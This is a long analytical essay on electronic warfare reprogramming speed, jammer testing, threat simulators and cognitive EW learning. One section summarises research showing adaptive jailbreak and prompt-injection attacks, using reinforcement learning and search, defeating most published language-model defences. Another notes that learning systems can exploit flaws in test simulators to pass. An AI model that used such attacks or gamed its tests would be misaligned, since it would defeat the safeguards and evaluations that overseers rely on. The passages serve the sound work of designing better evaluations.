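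An emergency update can also skip most of the intelligence work if someone has already recorded the radar in another region, or if the problem turns out to be an engineering fault in the sensor. The programmers can then start almost at once. Without a usable recording of the signal, no priority level will help, because collection depends on the opponent switching the radar on while a suitable sensor is nearby. A 24-hour release is therefore plausible for a signal that is only missing from one library, but much less plausible for one that is new to everybody.

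The people RAND interviewed said that a non-routine mission data update for one known threat could take weeks or months in the best case, which is longer than the goal in the manual. Part of the difference is that the manual's goal covers only one portion of the work, while the interviewees were describing all of it. They also described queues, because there were too few specialists and test computers, and old processors took a long time to simulate a threat. Vedula and colleagues warn that automating a single step would only lengthen the queue at the next one.

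The study then argues that weeks, and even hours, are too slow for the hardest cases. In peacetime, it accepts a year or more for threats that change slowly and weeks to months for the most important ones. In combat, it calls for updates within hours or days against less capable opponents. It calls for updates in real time, or within a few minutes at most, against radars that can generate new signals in software. The study's best-known conclusion, that systems must be able to reprogram in "seconds to minutes", comes from this last case.

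The case for reprogramming in seconds to minutes rests on interviews, doctrine and planning scenarios. The RAND team argues that advanced radars can change their signals this fast, or soon will. It also argues that reprogramming should be faster than what forces can already do about an unfamiliar radar, which is to share intelligence and coordinate an attack. That might take a few dozen minutes. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't measure how often opponents actually change their signals.

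Speeding up PACER WARE would not be enough to meet the requirement. Vedula and colleagues conclude that automating every step that can be automated would still not bring the whole process down to minutes. Nobody can send a recording to a laboratory, test a new response and return it to an aircraft in 30 seconds. Accepting the requirement therefore means accepting that the aircraft will sometimes use a response that no one has tested in that exact form.

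### The three-hour goal

The Air Force set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, partly to speed up reprogramming. In September 2023 its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, told reporters that the wing had been updating F-15s and B-52s quarterly and that this was not good enough. His "moonshot" goal was three hours, Breaking Defense reports. That would include sorting through data to detect a change, developing a software solution and deploying it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*.

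Nine months later, after an exercise called Rapid Raven, Koslov said that the wing was very close. He said in a webcast that more than half of the 70 electronic warfare systems the wing handles were at or below the three-hour mark (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). He added that the wing would need more resources to process data on the scale of a war.

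This is a big improvement on a quarterly schedule, but the exercise may not have tested the full goal. In Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the simulated cycle begins when the wing receives an emergency change request about a complex new emitter. By then somebody has noticed the emitter, which can be the slowest part of the process. Koslov's count also covers only speed, so a file finished in three hours would count as a success even if it identified the wrong radar.

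Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over in July 2024, kept the three-hour figure but described it differently. He wanted fixes to reach operational forces less than three hours after someone discovers a problem (DefenseScoop, 2024). That December he was at a trade show looking for software to pick out unfamiliar signals automatically. He had seen promising products but was "not sold yet", according to *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The wing can only recommend purchases, not make them. So six months after the three-hour announcement, detection still depended heavily on engineers reading through data.

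In September 2025 Fenner said that the wing had halved the time for waveform reprogramming in some cases. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) describes work that begins with the equipment a commander most wants to disrupt. Engineers study it, design signals against it and test how much disruption they cause. Only signals that pass a secret threshold go on to further modelling or a test range. The work appears to mainly involve jamming signals, which are a different product from a library of radars. Fenner also did not say how long reprogramming took before, so the halving can't be converted into hours or compared with the three-hour goal.

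### The F-35, where data moves faster than the program

Mission data updates for the F-35 have sped up, but its flight program has fallen behind. The aircraft record signals in flight, and after they land, engineers at reprogramming centres in the United States study the recordings. If the engineers find a significant change in the signals, they rewrite the mission data file and send it out.

This used to happen once or twice a year. The first complete loads took longer. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, estimated that the F-35 reprogramming laboratory would need 12 to 15 months, starting in the summer of 2017, to deliver one fully verified load. A Navy press release of October 2024, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the squadron that runs the laboratory with "cut[ting] days off" the timeline for Marine Corps F-35s and helping to halve production time. If halving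 production time saved only days, production can hardly have taken more than a few weeks before. The two figures probably describe different jobs, since revising a file is much less work than building and verifying a complete set.

In 2020, DOT&E found problems with testing as well as speed. The laboratory lacked the equipment to test mission data fully under realistic stress. The programme office had also cut funding for flight tests of new mission data, which left only laboratories that DOT&E considered inadequate. The programme was trying to deliver new software every six months, and mission data usually took longer than the rest of the package. As a result, the final combination of program and data received "minimal, if any, testing" before it reached squadrons, and users discovered significant problems in the field. The laboratory may have better equipment by now, but producing mission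 data faster does not by itself fix the testing problems.

The laboratory is also a target, because someone who altered a file there might affect every aircraft that loads it. Testers began trying to break into the laboratory's computers in the 2024 fiscal year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

The flight program has gone much worse. Version 30R08 first flew in developmental tests in December 2021. The programme planned three iterations. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, more than 45 months after the first flight, it had needed at least 13 and still had not released the version to squadrons. In February 2024 the operational test team stopped testing because of two critical deficiencies and poor stability. By then the programme was allowing 12 months to develop each version instead of six, according to DOT&E.

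DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 assessment, *F-35 Lightning II*, records 17 new deficiency reports against 30R08. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The F-35 received no new combat capability that year. If the regression tests were inadequate, the programme probably lost whatever time it saved on them to extra iterations.

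Because the mission data was separate from the program, the laboratory could keep producing data while the program was delayed. But a long delay leaves programmers with more problems that they can address only through the data.

### Releasing a file before all the tests are done

In a war, the choice will often be between a partly tested file today and a better-tested one next week. The wing has been trying out a faster process for this situation, called Agile Integrated Reprogramming. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes its central tool, the Mission Data Risk Matrix, which squadrons use to assess the risk in a file and explain it to commanders.

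Risk matrices usually combine how likely a failure is with how much harm it would do. For example, a new file might identify a missile radar in 48 of 50 laboratory trials, but nobody has checked whether it mistakes a friendly ship's radar for that threat. A crew flying towards the missile site tonight should probably load it, while a tanker crew that will stay 500 kilometres away, among friendly ships, should probably wait. The matrix gives commanders more to base this decision on than a pass or fail result.

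A rating can look more certain than the evidence behind it, though. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. The squadron tried the matrix at large exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1, but Aronson gives no results. The most useful result would be how often files rated low-risk later caused trouble.

The Air Force also tests the reprogramming process in exercises called SERENE BYTE. Headquarters directs the largest, which normally cover the process from collecting intelligence to checking the changed equipment in combat units. Major commands use smaller exercises to check whether emergency data reaches units, and wings use them for practice. A unit's commander can decline to take part in a major command's exercise but must report why.

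These exercises test whether the organisation can produce the next file, which a test of a single file cannot show. That ability matters more as files go out of date faster. The exercises are weaker evidence that the next file will work, because the organisers choose the change in advance and presumably choose one that the process can handle. Interviewees also told Vedula and colleagues that the Air Force had no standard way to grade a unit's readiness for electronic warfare. The wing is building a group to assess the systems on combat aircraft, and Losey reports that the group should be fully active in 2027.

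### What a day of testing costs

A simple calculation shows what testers are trading. If a threat changes every A days and each response takes R days, the system is current for a share

1 − R/A

of the time, or never if R is longer than A. Let A be 56 days, the eight-week upgrade interval that experts estimated for Ukraine in 2023.

| Response time | Share of time current |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 99.8% |
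| 3 days | 95% |
| 30 days | 46% |
| 180 days | 0% |

If a response takes 180 days, every update arrives after the opponent has changed again. Cutting the response time from 30 days to three gains 48 percentage points, and cutting it further to three hours gains only five more.

Each extra day of testing reduces the share of time the system is current by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points. If a flight test adds four days to a three-day response, the system is current 87.5% of the time instead of 95%. The test is worthwhile only if more than about 7.5% of updates would otherwise fail, assuming that a faulty update is useless until the next one arrives and that the test catches every fault without further delay.

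This overstates the loss from testing, because the formula treats an out-of-date system as worthless. An old library still identifies all the radars that have not changed. If the changed radar accounts for one dangerous encounter in ten, a day's delay loses 0.18 points instead of 1.8. A bad file, however, could make the system fail in the other nine encounters as well. The same four-day flight test would then be justified if it prevented one complete failure in about 140 updates.

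The right amount of testing depends on how much of the danger comes from the changed signal. Testing less, and so risking errors in the rest of the library, is justified when one unfamiliar missile causes a large share of the trouble, as the SA-6 did in 1973, but not when one radar among hundreds changes slightly. The Air Force's priority levels roughly follow this distinction.

The formula also assumes that changes arrive at regular intervals and that work on each one starts immediately. If they arrive at random, 56 days apart on average, and the centre can work on several at once, the share becomes e^(−R/A). That gives 95% for a three-day response, 59% for 30 days and 4% for 180. The shares for the slower responses are higher than with regular intervals because some of the gaps between changes are long.

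A bigger problem is that the opponent may be reacting to the update itself. An opponent whose new signal still works has little reason to change it again, so the next change comes some time after the update. The system is then current for L/(L + R) of the time, as in the earlier calculation of working life. If each update lasts 56 days, that is 95% of the time with a three-day response and 65% with a 30-day response. However, L may fall, because crews who suddenly start avoiding or jamming the missile radar show its owners that someone has recognised the new interval. If faster updates led the opponent to respond within ten days, a three-day response would keep the system current only 77% of the time.

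The opponent can also choose when to fight. A system that is current 95% of the time is out of date for three days in every 56, and an opponent with a reserve mode can make sure that it attacks during those three days. The eight-week average is irrelevant to such an attack. Israel destroyed 17 missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley in one day, so an update that takes three hours instead of three days could arrive before the fighting is over.

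## Building an opponent to test against

Testers can't use the opponent's own radars, so they build imitations. If ô is the imitation and o₀ is the real opponent on the same day, the testers measure P(s₀, ô, e₀), but the user wants to know P(s₀, o₀, e₀). This difference exists before either side has changed anything, and more trials don't reduce it.

### From computer models to open-air ranges

Testers usually take a new jammer through four stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go.

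| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model | Nothing | Whether the design could work, over thousands of simulated engagements | Anything the programmers did not include |
| Hardware-in-the-loop laboratory | The jammer, wired to signal generators | Whether its processor keeps up with many radars at once | Antennas, aircraft, weather |
| Installed-system chamber | The whole aircraft, standing still | Blocked antennas and interference between the aircraft's own devices | Movement, terrain, long distances |
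| Open-air range | Aircraft, crew, terrain and ground emitters | Whether a crew can use the jammer in flight | Dense modern defences, secret signals, live missiles |

The chamber is a large room whose lining absorbs radio waves. The largest in the world is at Edwards Air Force Base in California and can hold almost any American military aircraft. The base calls it a "virtual open-air range". The walls also keep signals in, so testers can try out reserve modes there.

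Even tests on an open-air range rely on computer simulation to determine whether a missile would have hit, because testers can't fire missiles at an aircraft with a crew in it. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its report for the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E calls for better models of this kind and better methods of deciding which aircraft survived. An error in the missile model would affect the test results even if the flight test looked realistic.

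The American ranges also have too little airspace for modern long-range systems and too few emitters to reproduce the crowded signals of a real war. DOT&E wants mobile receivers that record what each emitter on the range sent. Without such records, it can be hard to tell whether a warning receiver missed a threat or the threat simulator malfunctioned. If a system learns in flight, the records would also be the only independent account of the signals it learned from.

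Range time is scarce, so testers have to choose which tests to run on a range. Jeremy Twaits of NI, which sells test instruments, suggests in Mobility Engineering that testers rank cases by the likelihood and severity of failure. Direction-finding tests need real antennas, because small physical differences affect the measured angle. Twaits thinks simulation may be enough to test how a system makes decisions in response to an adversary. That is reasonable for the system's own software, but the simulated adversary also has to make realistic decisions, and testers usually know least about those.

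### Predicting the result before the test

In June 1994 the Pentagon set out a standard procedure for testing EW systems, which Congress had demanded. The Department of Defense's *A Description of the DoD Test and Evaluation Process for Electronic Warfare* (1994) has five steps:

1. Identify what the decision maker needs to know.
2. Estimate the results and work out what data the test must collect.
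3. Run the test.
4. Compare the expected results with the measured ones.
5. Weigh the findings against other information, such as cost and urgency.

The estimate in the second step matters because engineers can explain almost any result after they have seen it. A written prediction shows whether they understood the system beforehand.

Suppose a model predicts that a radar will burn through a jammer's noise at 25 kilometres, but in the first flight test it burns through at 40. The jamming-to-signal ratio changes with the square of the range, so the jamming must have been about 4 decibels weaker than the model assumed. The engineers could make the model match the flight by lowering the jammer's power by 4 decibels, but they still would not know why the jamming was weaker.

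A better response is to go back to the earlier stages. If the jammer produces full power in the laboratory, the fault probably lies in how it is installed. The chamber might show that a fuel tank blocks the antenna in one direction. The engineers add the tank to the model, which again predicts burn-through at 25 kilometres when the aircraft approaches from the other side. A second flight can test this prediction. If burn-through still happens at 40 kilometres, the fuel tank explanation is wrong or incomplete.

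This procedure corrects errors in the model of the jammer much more reliably than errors in the model of the opponent. Engineers can take their own jammer apart, but the range only has an imitation of the opponent's radar. If that imitation has the same mistake as the computer model, prediction and measurement will agree despite the mistake.

### How simulated threats go wrong

Testers build threat simulators from descriptions supplied by intelligence agencies. An intercepted signal shows what a radar transmits but reveals little about its receiver, which is the part that jamming affects. Analysts have to infer how the receiver filters noise, rejects false echoes and determines that it has lost the target. So two teams could build simulators that transmit identical pulses and still reach different conclusions about whether a jammer works.

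Captured equipment would answer many of these questions, but it may be old by the time anyone gets hold of it. It also might not show how an opponent's crews use the radar, or contain the software they would load in a war. The simulator will also lack any modes the opponent is holding in reserve.

DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community to use in operational testing. It adds that peer adversaries are developing weapons faster than the United States can develop validated, high-fidelity models of them. Even if a ship did well against both models in many repeated runs, testers would have learned little about how it handles a variety of threats.

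Some simulators play back recordings of real signals, which avoids many of the errors that come from imitating them, but a recording can't react. Twaits notes that in tests of driver-assistance systems, recorded drives are extremely realistic, but when the car brakes in the simulation, the recorded traffic carries on as before.

How much this matters depends on the system being tested. A warning receiver only receives signals, so a recording is a fairly good test of its ability to identify radars. A jammer is supposed to change what the radar does. If the radar was tracking an unjammed aircraft when it was recorded, the recorded signal will continue to show tracking no matter what the jammer transmits. Testers can check that the jammer chose the right technique from its table, but not whether the technique worked.

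Recordings can also lose information that a learning system might use. Many simulators store each pulse as a short list of measurements, like the one a warning receiver makes, and generate a clean new pulse from the list. Twaits recommends storing samples of the whole waveform instead, since the list may not capture everything a cognitive radar can do. NI sells equipment for generating such waveforms, but the technical argument is sound, because a system trained on full waveforms could behave differently when tested on pulses generated from lists.

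### Angry Kitten and opponents that react

A reactive simulator changes its signals in response to the system under test. The best-known American example is a jamming pod called Angry Kitten, which the Georgia Tech Research Institute began developing in about 2012. It uses digital radio-frequency memory, which records a radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy that can create false targets or hide real ones. Angry Kitten imitates a jammer, so it is used to test radars and their crews, whereas testing a jammer requires a reactive radar.

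According to Georgia Tech, as reported by Breaking Defense (2022), the pod uses machine learning to choose a jamming technique, assess whether it worked and respond to the adversary's own electronic attack. If a radar crew in a test escaped the jamming by changing frequency, the pod could detect this and try another technique, which a recording could not do.

People's ability to reprogram the pod quickly is better documented. Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* describes trials at China Lake, California, in April 2022 in which the pod received new software between flights. Soldier Systems Daily reports that government programmers can update it in days, whereas a change through the contractor would take months. These updates let testers present a new opponent each morning, but they don't show how well the pod adapts by itself during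 a flight. Vedula and colleagues discuss Angry Kitten under adaptive EW, which follows rules. They see part of its value in a common language for describing jamming techniques, which might eventually let programmers write mission data for many systems in the same form.

Accounts of the pod's origins differ. Vedula et al. and Breaking Defense write that Georgia Tech built it to simulate enemy systems. Mobility Engineering's *Electronic Warfare Development Targets Fully Adaptive Threat Response Technology* says the project began as research on new jammers to defeat hostile radar, and the journalist Eric Tegler calls threat simulation an "ancillary use". The Air Force used the pod first as a mock adversary and then began trying it as a real jammer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Angry Kitten' EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* reports tests on a rescue aircraft.

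The pod's move from mock adversary to weapon suggests that it is a capable jammer, but not that it behaves like a Russian or Chinese one. A reactive simulator needs rules or a learning procedure for choosing its next move, and its builders have even less intelligence about how an opponent makes choices than about the pulses it transmits. Crews who train against the pod long enough may become good at beating Georgia Tech's idea of an opponent rather than a real one.

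Reactive opponents also make results harder to compare. With recorded signals, testers can give two versions of a system the same inputs and examine each difference. With a reactive opponent, the two versions go through different engagements, so testers need many runs. Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 independent runs of each version. It therefore makes sense to keep fixed recordings for regression tests and use reactive opponents to look for failures nobody has anticipated.

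Twaits compares testing cognitive EW with judging how well a child plays chess. There are far too many positions to quiz the child on each, so you arrange games against other children of similar strength. But a child who beats the same three opponents every week may have learned only their habits, so the opponents have to be able to learn too.

### The ALQ-165, which failed its test and then deployed

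In a test, the choice of baseline can matter as much as how realistic the opponent is. The ALQ-165, or Airborne Self-Protection Jammer, entered full-scale development in 1979 to protect American fighters from radar-guided missiles. DOT&E's *AN/ALQ-165 Airborne Self-Protection Jammer (ASPJ)*, from 1999, gives its history.

Testers put early versions of the jammer through five phases of operational testing in 1988 and 1989. These versions missed key performance criteria and did not properly represent the production model. Low-rate production began in 1989 anyway. In 1990 a Pentagon board agreed to revise the measures of effectiveness, and the Air Force, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the programme, decided not to use the jammer on its F-16s.

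The main test of production-standard jammers, on the Navy's F/A-18C, ended in May 1992. The revised requirement set a minimum improvement in survivability for a strike force carrying the jammer, compared with the same kind of force without it. The jammer did not meet that requirement. It also failed on reliability, largely because its built-in test kept reporting faults that did not exist.

Navy testers instead compared the new jammer with the ALQ-126B, which Navy aircraft already carried, and found that with current tactics the new one did not do significantly better. GAO reported this finding to Senators William Roth and David Pryor in a March 1993 letter headed *Electronic warfare*. The two senators had already proposed barring money for the jammer, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record's *AN/ALQ-165 Airborne Self Protection Jammer (ASPJ)* (1992). In December 1992 the Pentagon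 told the Navy to comply with that year's defence authorisation act, and the Navy ended production.

By then it had about 100 of the jammers. The Navy got permission to put them on its F-14D fighters, which would have needed expensive changes to carry any other self-protection jammer. Because the only alternative was no jammer, the testers asked an easier question: "Is the F-14D more survivable with ASPJ than without it?" The Pentagon also let foreign governments buy the jammer. GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (1994) concluded that selling the jammer's software after the failed tests did not violate military policy.

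In June 1995 a surface-to-air missile shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia. The commander in Bosnia urgently asked for better protection, and the ALQ-165 jammer was the only suitable system quickly available for the F/A-18C and D. The Navy ran limited tests to confirm that the jammer worked with the updated aircraft and that its effectiveness against the threats in Bosnia still matched the 1992 results. The Secretary of Defense then approved its use. Congress later provided $48.4 million for 36 more, and the Navy chose an upgraded version as the interim jammer for its newer F/A-18E and F.

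The decisions are compatible, so they don't show that the 1992 test was wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike force loses 10 aircraft in 100 dangerous engagements without a jammer, 7 with the old jammer and 6 with the new one, and that the requirement allows 5. The new jammer fails. It is also hard to distinguish from the old one, since reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 9,500 engagements with each. But fitting it to an aircraft that would otherwise have no jammer would still be sensible.

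The deployment isn't evidence that the jammer was better than the testers thought, either. DOT&E records no engagement over Bosnia in which the jammer defeated a missile. The commander also needed protection from a few particular threats, while the original requirement covered a wider range. The 1992 data were useful in 1995 because testers could look up the results for those threats, which they couldn't have done if the only recorded result had been "not effective".

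GAO blamed the programme's troubles partly on premature production and recommended that the Pentagon require satisfactory performance before authorising it. That is good advice, although in this case the Pentagon had jammers to send because production had started early. The Pentagon's 1994 procedure warns against wholly numerical requirements that a "good enough" system would fail, and against wholly qualitative ones that leave the verdict to personal opinion.

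### Learning the test equipment

A learning system might exploit flaws in a simulator on its own, while a conventional jammer can do so only if its programmers put those flaws in its tables. Vedula and colleagues warn that, without care, cognitive EW systems will learn the "unintentional modulations" of the test equipment instead of the threat's.

Every transmitter has small imperfections. Its frequency may overshoot slightly at the start of each pulse, or its clock may drift as it warms up. These are useful in combat, because a radar that can change its intended signals at will may still be identifiable by its manufacturing flaws. The hope in the RAND study is that machine learning will find such clues, so engineers can't solve the problem by forbidding the system to use them.

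Good recordings of foreign radars with reliable labels are scarce, so developers fill the gap with simulated signals. If the same signal generator also produces the test signals, the system may pass because it recognises the generator. A learning jammer could also find a bug in the simulated radar's tracking software and score highly with a technique that would not work against a real radar.

One check is to hold out whole simulators. Three teams could build simulators of the same radar from the same intelligence, using different hardware and no shared code. Engineers would train the system on simulators A and B and test it on C, then repeat the process holding out A and then B. If the system identified 97% of fresh signals from A and B but only 71% from C, part of what it learned from A and B would not carry over to C.

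That gap would not prove that the system had learned transmitter flaws, because team C might have interpreted the intelligence differently. To tell the two explanations apart, A can always play a missile radar and B a friendly one during training, then the two can exchange programs for the test. A system that learned the radars will still identify them, while one that learned the transmitters will call the missile radar friendly.

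The number of simulators limits what this check can establish. Suppose performance varies between simulators with a standard deviation of σ_b, and between trials on the same simulator with a standard deviation of σ_w. With k simulators and n trials on each, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn))

More trials shrink only the second term. If σ_b is 10 percentage points and there are three simulators, the standard error can't fall below 5.8 points, even with a million pulses from each. Getting it down to 2 points would take 25 simulators, which would be too expensive for most threats. The calculation shows why a huge number of test pulses can be weak evidence when they come from only a few simulators.

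Independent teams can also make the same mistake, because they may buy the same signal generator chip and will all inherit any error in the intelligence. Only the real radar, or recordings from it, can expose a shared error, so saving some of the best recordings for testing would be sensible even though developers will want them for training.

A held-out simulator also loses its value with use. Once engineers have seen the results and adjusted the system to improve them, the simulator is effectively part of the training. A system that learns during operation starts adapting to the simulator as soon as the test begins, so testers need to save its state beforehand and restore it afterwards. (Measuring how well it learns is a separate task.)

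### What machine learning found about fixed attacks

Machine-learning researchers have tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attackers. A fixed evaluation runs existing attacks, usually ones developed against other systems. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies the defence and designs an attack against it.

Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 published defences and got around all of them. Many of the original papers had tried to include adaptive attacks, but often by adjusting a standard attack without aiming it at whatever made the defence work. The problem was test design more than effort, much like testing a jammer only against the radars its designers had in mind.

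Five years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025) found a similar result for language models. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

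The attackers used several general methods, including reinforcement learning and automated search, and could try repeatedly and learn from the results. The study also drew on a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every defence they faced. The prize money was modest compared with what a government, or even a well-organised criminal group, could spend.

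The two studies show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very little evidence that a defence will stop an opponent who adapts. They don't show that every defence fails, because researchers chose which ones to attack. The evidence is indirect for EW, where a radar crew may get a few minutes with an aircraft and never learn exactly what its jammer did. An attacker on a language model can often make thousands of attempts easily and see each result at once.

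### How many attempts to allow

Developers sometimes reply that it is unfair to test a defence against an attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge of it. They have a point, because almost any defence will eventually fail such a test, and the failure doesn't show whether the defence takes an hour or a year to beat. Real attackers also have to pay for computing, and services can limit their attempts or close their accounts.

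Repetition alone can also account for part of the difference between two published success rates. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

which reaches 95% at about 300 attempts, with no learning at all. A fair comparison gives the fixed and the adaptive attacker the same number of attempts and counts successes in the same way.

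But the objection is a reason to set a budget for the attacker, not to go back to fixed attacks. Testers can report how often the attacker succeeds after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and with different levels of knowledge about the defence. Users can then choose the figure that fits their situation, and developers can show that a defence made attacks harder even if it didn't stop them.

EW testers could use physical limits to set how many attempts a simulated opponent gets. Suppose a radar can watch an aircraft for 60 seconds on each pass and needs two seconds to try a new signal and judge the result, which gives it 30 attempts. If the opponent's radars share what they learn over 200 passes, they get 6,000. A simulator that resets its memory after each flight tests only the first case. To test the second, testers have to let it keep its memory from one flight to the next, including what it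 learned from the passes it lost.

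## How a cognitive electronic warfare system learns during a mission

A reprogramming centre studies an unfamiliar signal, works out what probably sent it and writes a response. A cognitive EW system has to do all this itself in flight. It also has to judge whether its response helped and change its model accordingly. Haigh, who wrote a textbook on the subject with Julia Andrusenko, describes this as a loop that runs throughout the mission.

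### One pass through the loop

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the system stores or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Radio energy at the antenna | Pulse measurements or samples of the waveform | Recent signal history |
| Group and classify | Measurements and samples | Groups of signals, each with a probable sender | A record of each emitter |
| Flag novelty | Groups and known examples | A "known" or "unfamiliar" mark | A provisional entry for a new emitter |
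| Choose a response | The situation and the expected effect of each option | One response | The effect it expects |
| Observe | Signals received afterwards | An estimate of the actual effect | The result of this attempt |
| Update | Expected and estimated effects | A revised model | The classifier, the expectations, or both |

Detecting an unfamiliar radar requires a separate step because many classifiers assign probabilities that add up to 100% across the classes they were trained on. A radar that belongs to none of those classes still gets a best match, sometimes with high confidence. One remedy is to measure how far a signal is from all known examples and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

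The threshold for flagging a signal as new is hard to set. Suppose the system correctly recognizes 99.9% of signal groups from known radars, and an aircraft meets 10,000 such groups and one new radar on a flight. The system will raise about ten false flags, so even if it catches the new radar, only about one flag in 11 will be real. If the threshold is set to flag fewer signals, there will be fewer false flags, but the system might miss a new radar that resembles an old one.

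An unfamiliar emitter's behaviour can show that it is a threat when its measurements don't identify it. Vedula and colleagues give the example of a radar that suddenly turns on, changes its waveform and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft. Such a radar is probably a threat even if it matches nothing in the library. Crews may also have habits, such as testing a radar at the same time each day, that a system with a long enough memory could recognise.

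Choosing a response can involve either replanning or learning, which Haigh treats separately. A system replans when conditions change and it picks a different action using the expectations it already has. It learns when it changes the expectations. A simple learning rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where the estimate is a response's chance of success, the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If the old estimate is 50% and α is 0.2, one success raises it to 60%. If α is 1, one success raises it to 100%, and a single lucky result outweighs everything the system knew before.

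### Few examples, no labels and a small computer

Commercial machine learning usually relies on large sets of human-labelled examples. In a conference abstract, Haigh argues that electronic warfare systems can't wait until after the mission to learn and can't rely on human supervision. She argues that they must also learn from a single observation, because a radar's rare mode may get the crew killed before the system has observed it several times.

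At the extreme, the system may have only one observation to learn from. If a radar watches an aircraft for a minute, the system might get a few dozen chances to try something and see what happens. But those attempts all involve the same radar, crew and terrain, so they provide less information than the same number of separate encounters.

Labels are missing because nobody on the aircraft knows for certain what sent each signal. Analysts can sometimes identify the source later from other intelligence, but the crew sees only what the equipment displays. The system therefore has to label signals itself from what it observes, and some of those labels will be wrong.

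The third shortage is computing power. Haigh gives the example of a cognitive radio-frequency system that might face a petabyte of data a minute. Sending one minute of that data over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about three months, so the aircraft has to process the data on board and discard nearly all of it. Engineers decide before the flight what the system keeps, which limits what it can learn. Vedula and colleagues say cognitive systems will probably also need extra memory, which may restrict where they can be installed at first.

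The system also can't try every option. By Haigh's count, a single transceiver may have more than 1,000 parameters that software can control. Even with only two settings each, 1,000 parameters would have about 10^301 combinations. The system therefore has to estimate the effects of most actions from the few it has tried. Haigh gives an example with six environments and ten options (nine countermeasures and doing nothing). The system has measured only some of the 60 combinations, and a model estimates the rest. Those estimates are useful only if similar environments produce similar results.

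### A frozen network with a small final stage

A deep network passes a signal through many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. It can find patterns that engineers would not have thought to measure, but training it takes many examples and a lot of computing. Retraining the whole network on one new signal could also make it worse at recognising the old ones.

Haigh recommends training the deep network before the mission, freezing it, and retraining only a small, fast classifier in flight. In symbols,

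z = f(x) (frozen)
p = softmax(Wz + b) (retrained)

Here x is the signal, and f is the deep network that turns it into a short list of numbers, z. The final stage uses the weights W and b to give each class a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The final stage could instead be a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes.

If f has 5 million weights, z has 128 numbers and there are 20 classes, the final stage has 20 × 129 = 2,580 weights, about 0.05% of the total. Learning to recognise one more radar adds 129 weights.

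Testers can examine f before the flight as they would any other fixed program, and in particular can check which signals it separates. If two radars produce the same z, a final stage that receives only z cannot be retrained to tell them apart. Haigh's design reduces this risk by also giving the final stage some traditional measurements, such as the interval between pulses. If f ignores the interval because it never mattered in training, the final stage can still use it.

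Freezing f also makes updates quick to check. The system could carry the stored z values of 10,000 known signals and rescore them after each update to see whether learning a new radar had made it worse at recognizing old ones. Rescoring them takes about 26 million multiplications, a small fraction of a second on a modern processor.

Nobody can verify the final weights beforehand, and even a few weights can do harm. Raising one number in b far enough would put every signal in the same class, so the system could classify a missile radar as a weather radar. The frozen network limits what the system can learn to distinguish, but it doesn't limit how badly the system can misclassify signals.

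The system can also learn only a limited amount from one example. A final stage could store the z of the new signal and match later signals to the nearest stored example, but a single example may be unusual, perhaps because the signal bounced off a hill. Averaging four independent examples halves the typical error in locating the centre of the class compared with using one, but the system may not receive four during a mission.

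### What physics can add

Physical knowledge can replace some of the missing examples. For instance, a system might need to predict how strong a radar's signal will be as the aircraft approaches. A purely empirical model with one measurement, taken at 100 kilometres, has no basis for a prediction at 50. Physics supplies one, the inverse-square rule for one-way signals:

P(R) = P(R₀) − 20 log₁₀(R/R₀) + g

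P(R) is the signal strength in decibels at range R, and R₀ is the range of the first measurement. The equation predicts that the signal will be 6 decibels stronger at 50 kilometres. The system only has to learn g, the correction for terrain, weather and its own antenna.

Haigh calls this hybrid learning and reports that it outperforms purely empirical models, especially when data is limited and conditions change. That is plausible where the physics is certain, but less certain when the opponent controls some of the variables. If the radar's crew reduced its power as the aircraft approached, the model would predict a stronger signal than the aircraft received, and the system might attribute the difference to terrain.

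Engineers can also build in what experienced people know. Vedula and colleagues point out that an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, can be built from interviews with analysts and so needs much less battlefield data. They warn that an inexperienced user of machine learning may struggle to outperform a carefully made expert system. The warning is reasonable, but their evidence for it comes from a study of credit scoring rather than radar.

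### Judging whether the response worked

Observation is probably the weakest step in the loop, because a jammer cannot see the opponent's screen and has to infer from the radar's later transmissions whether it disrupted the radar. DARPA calls for this kind of inference in its description of the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme, which asks for systems that assess their countermeasures from threat behaviours they can observe over the air.

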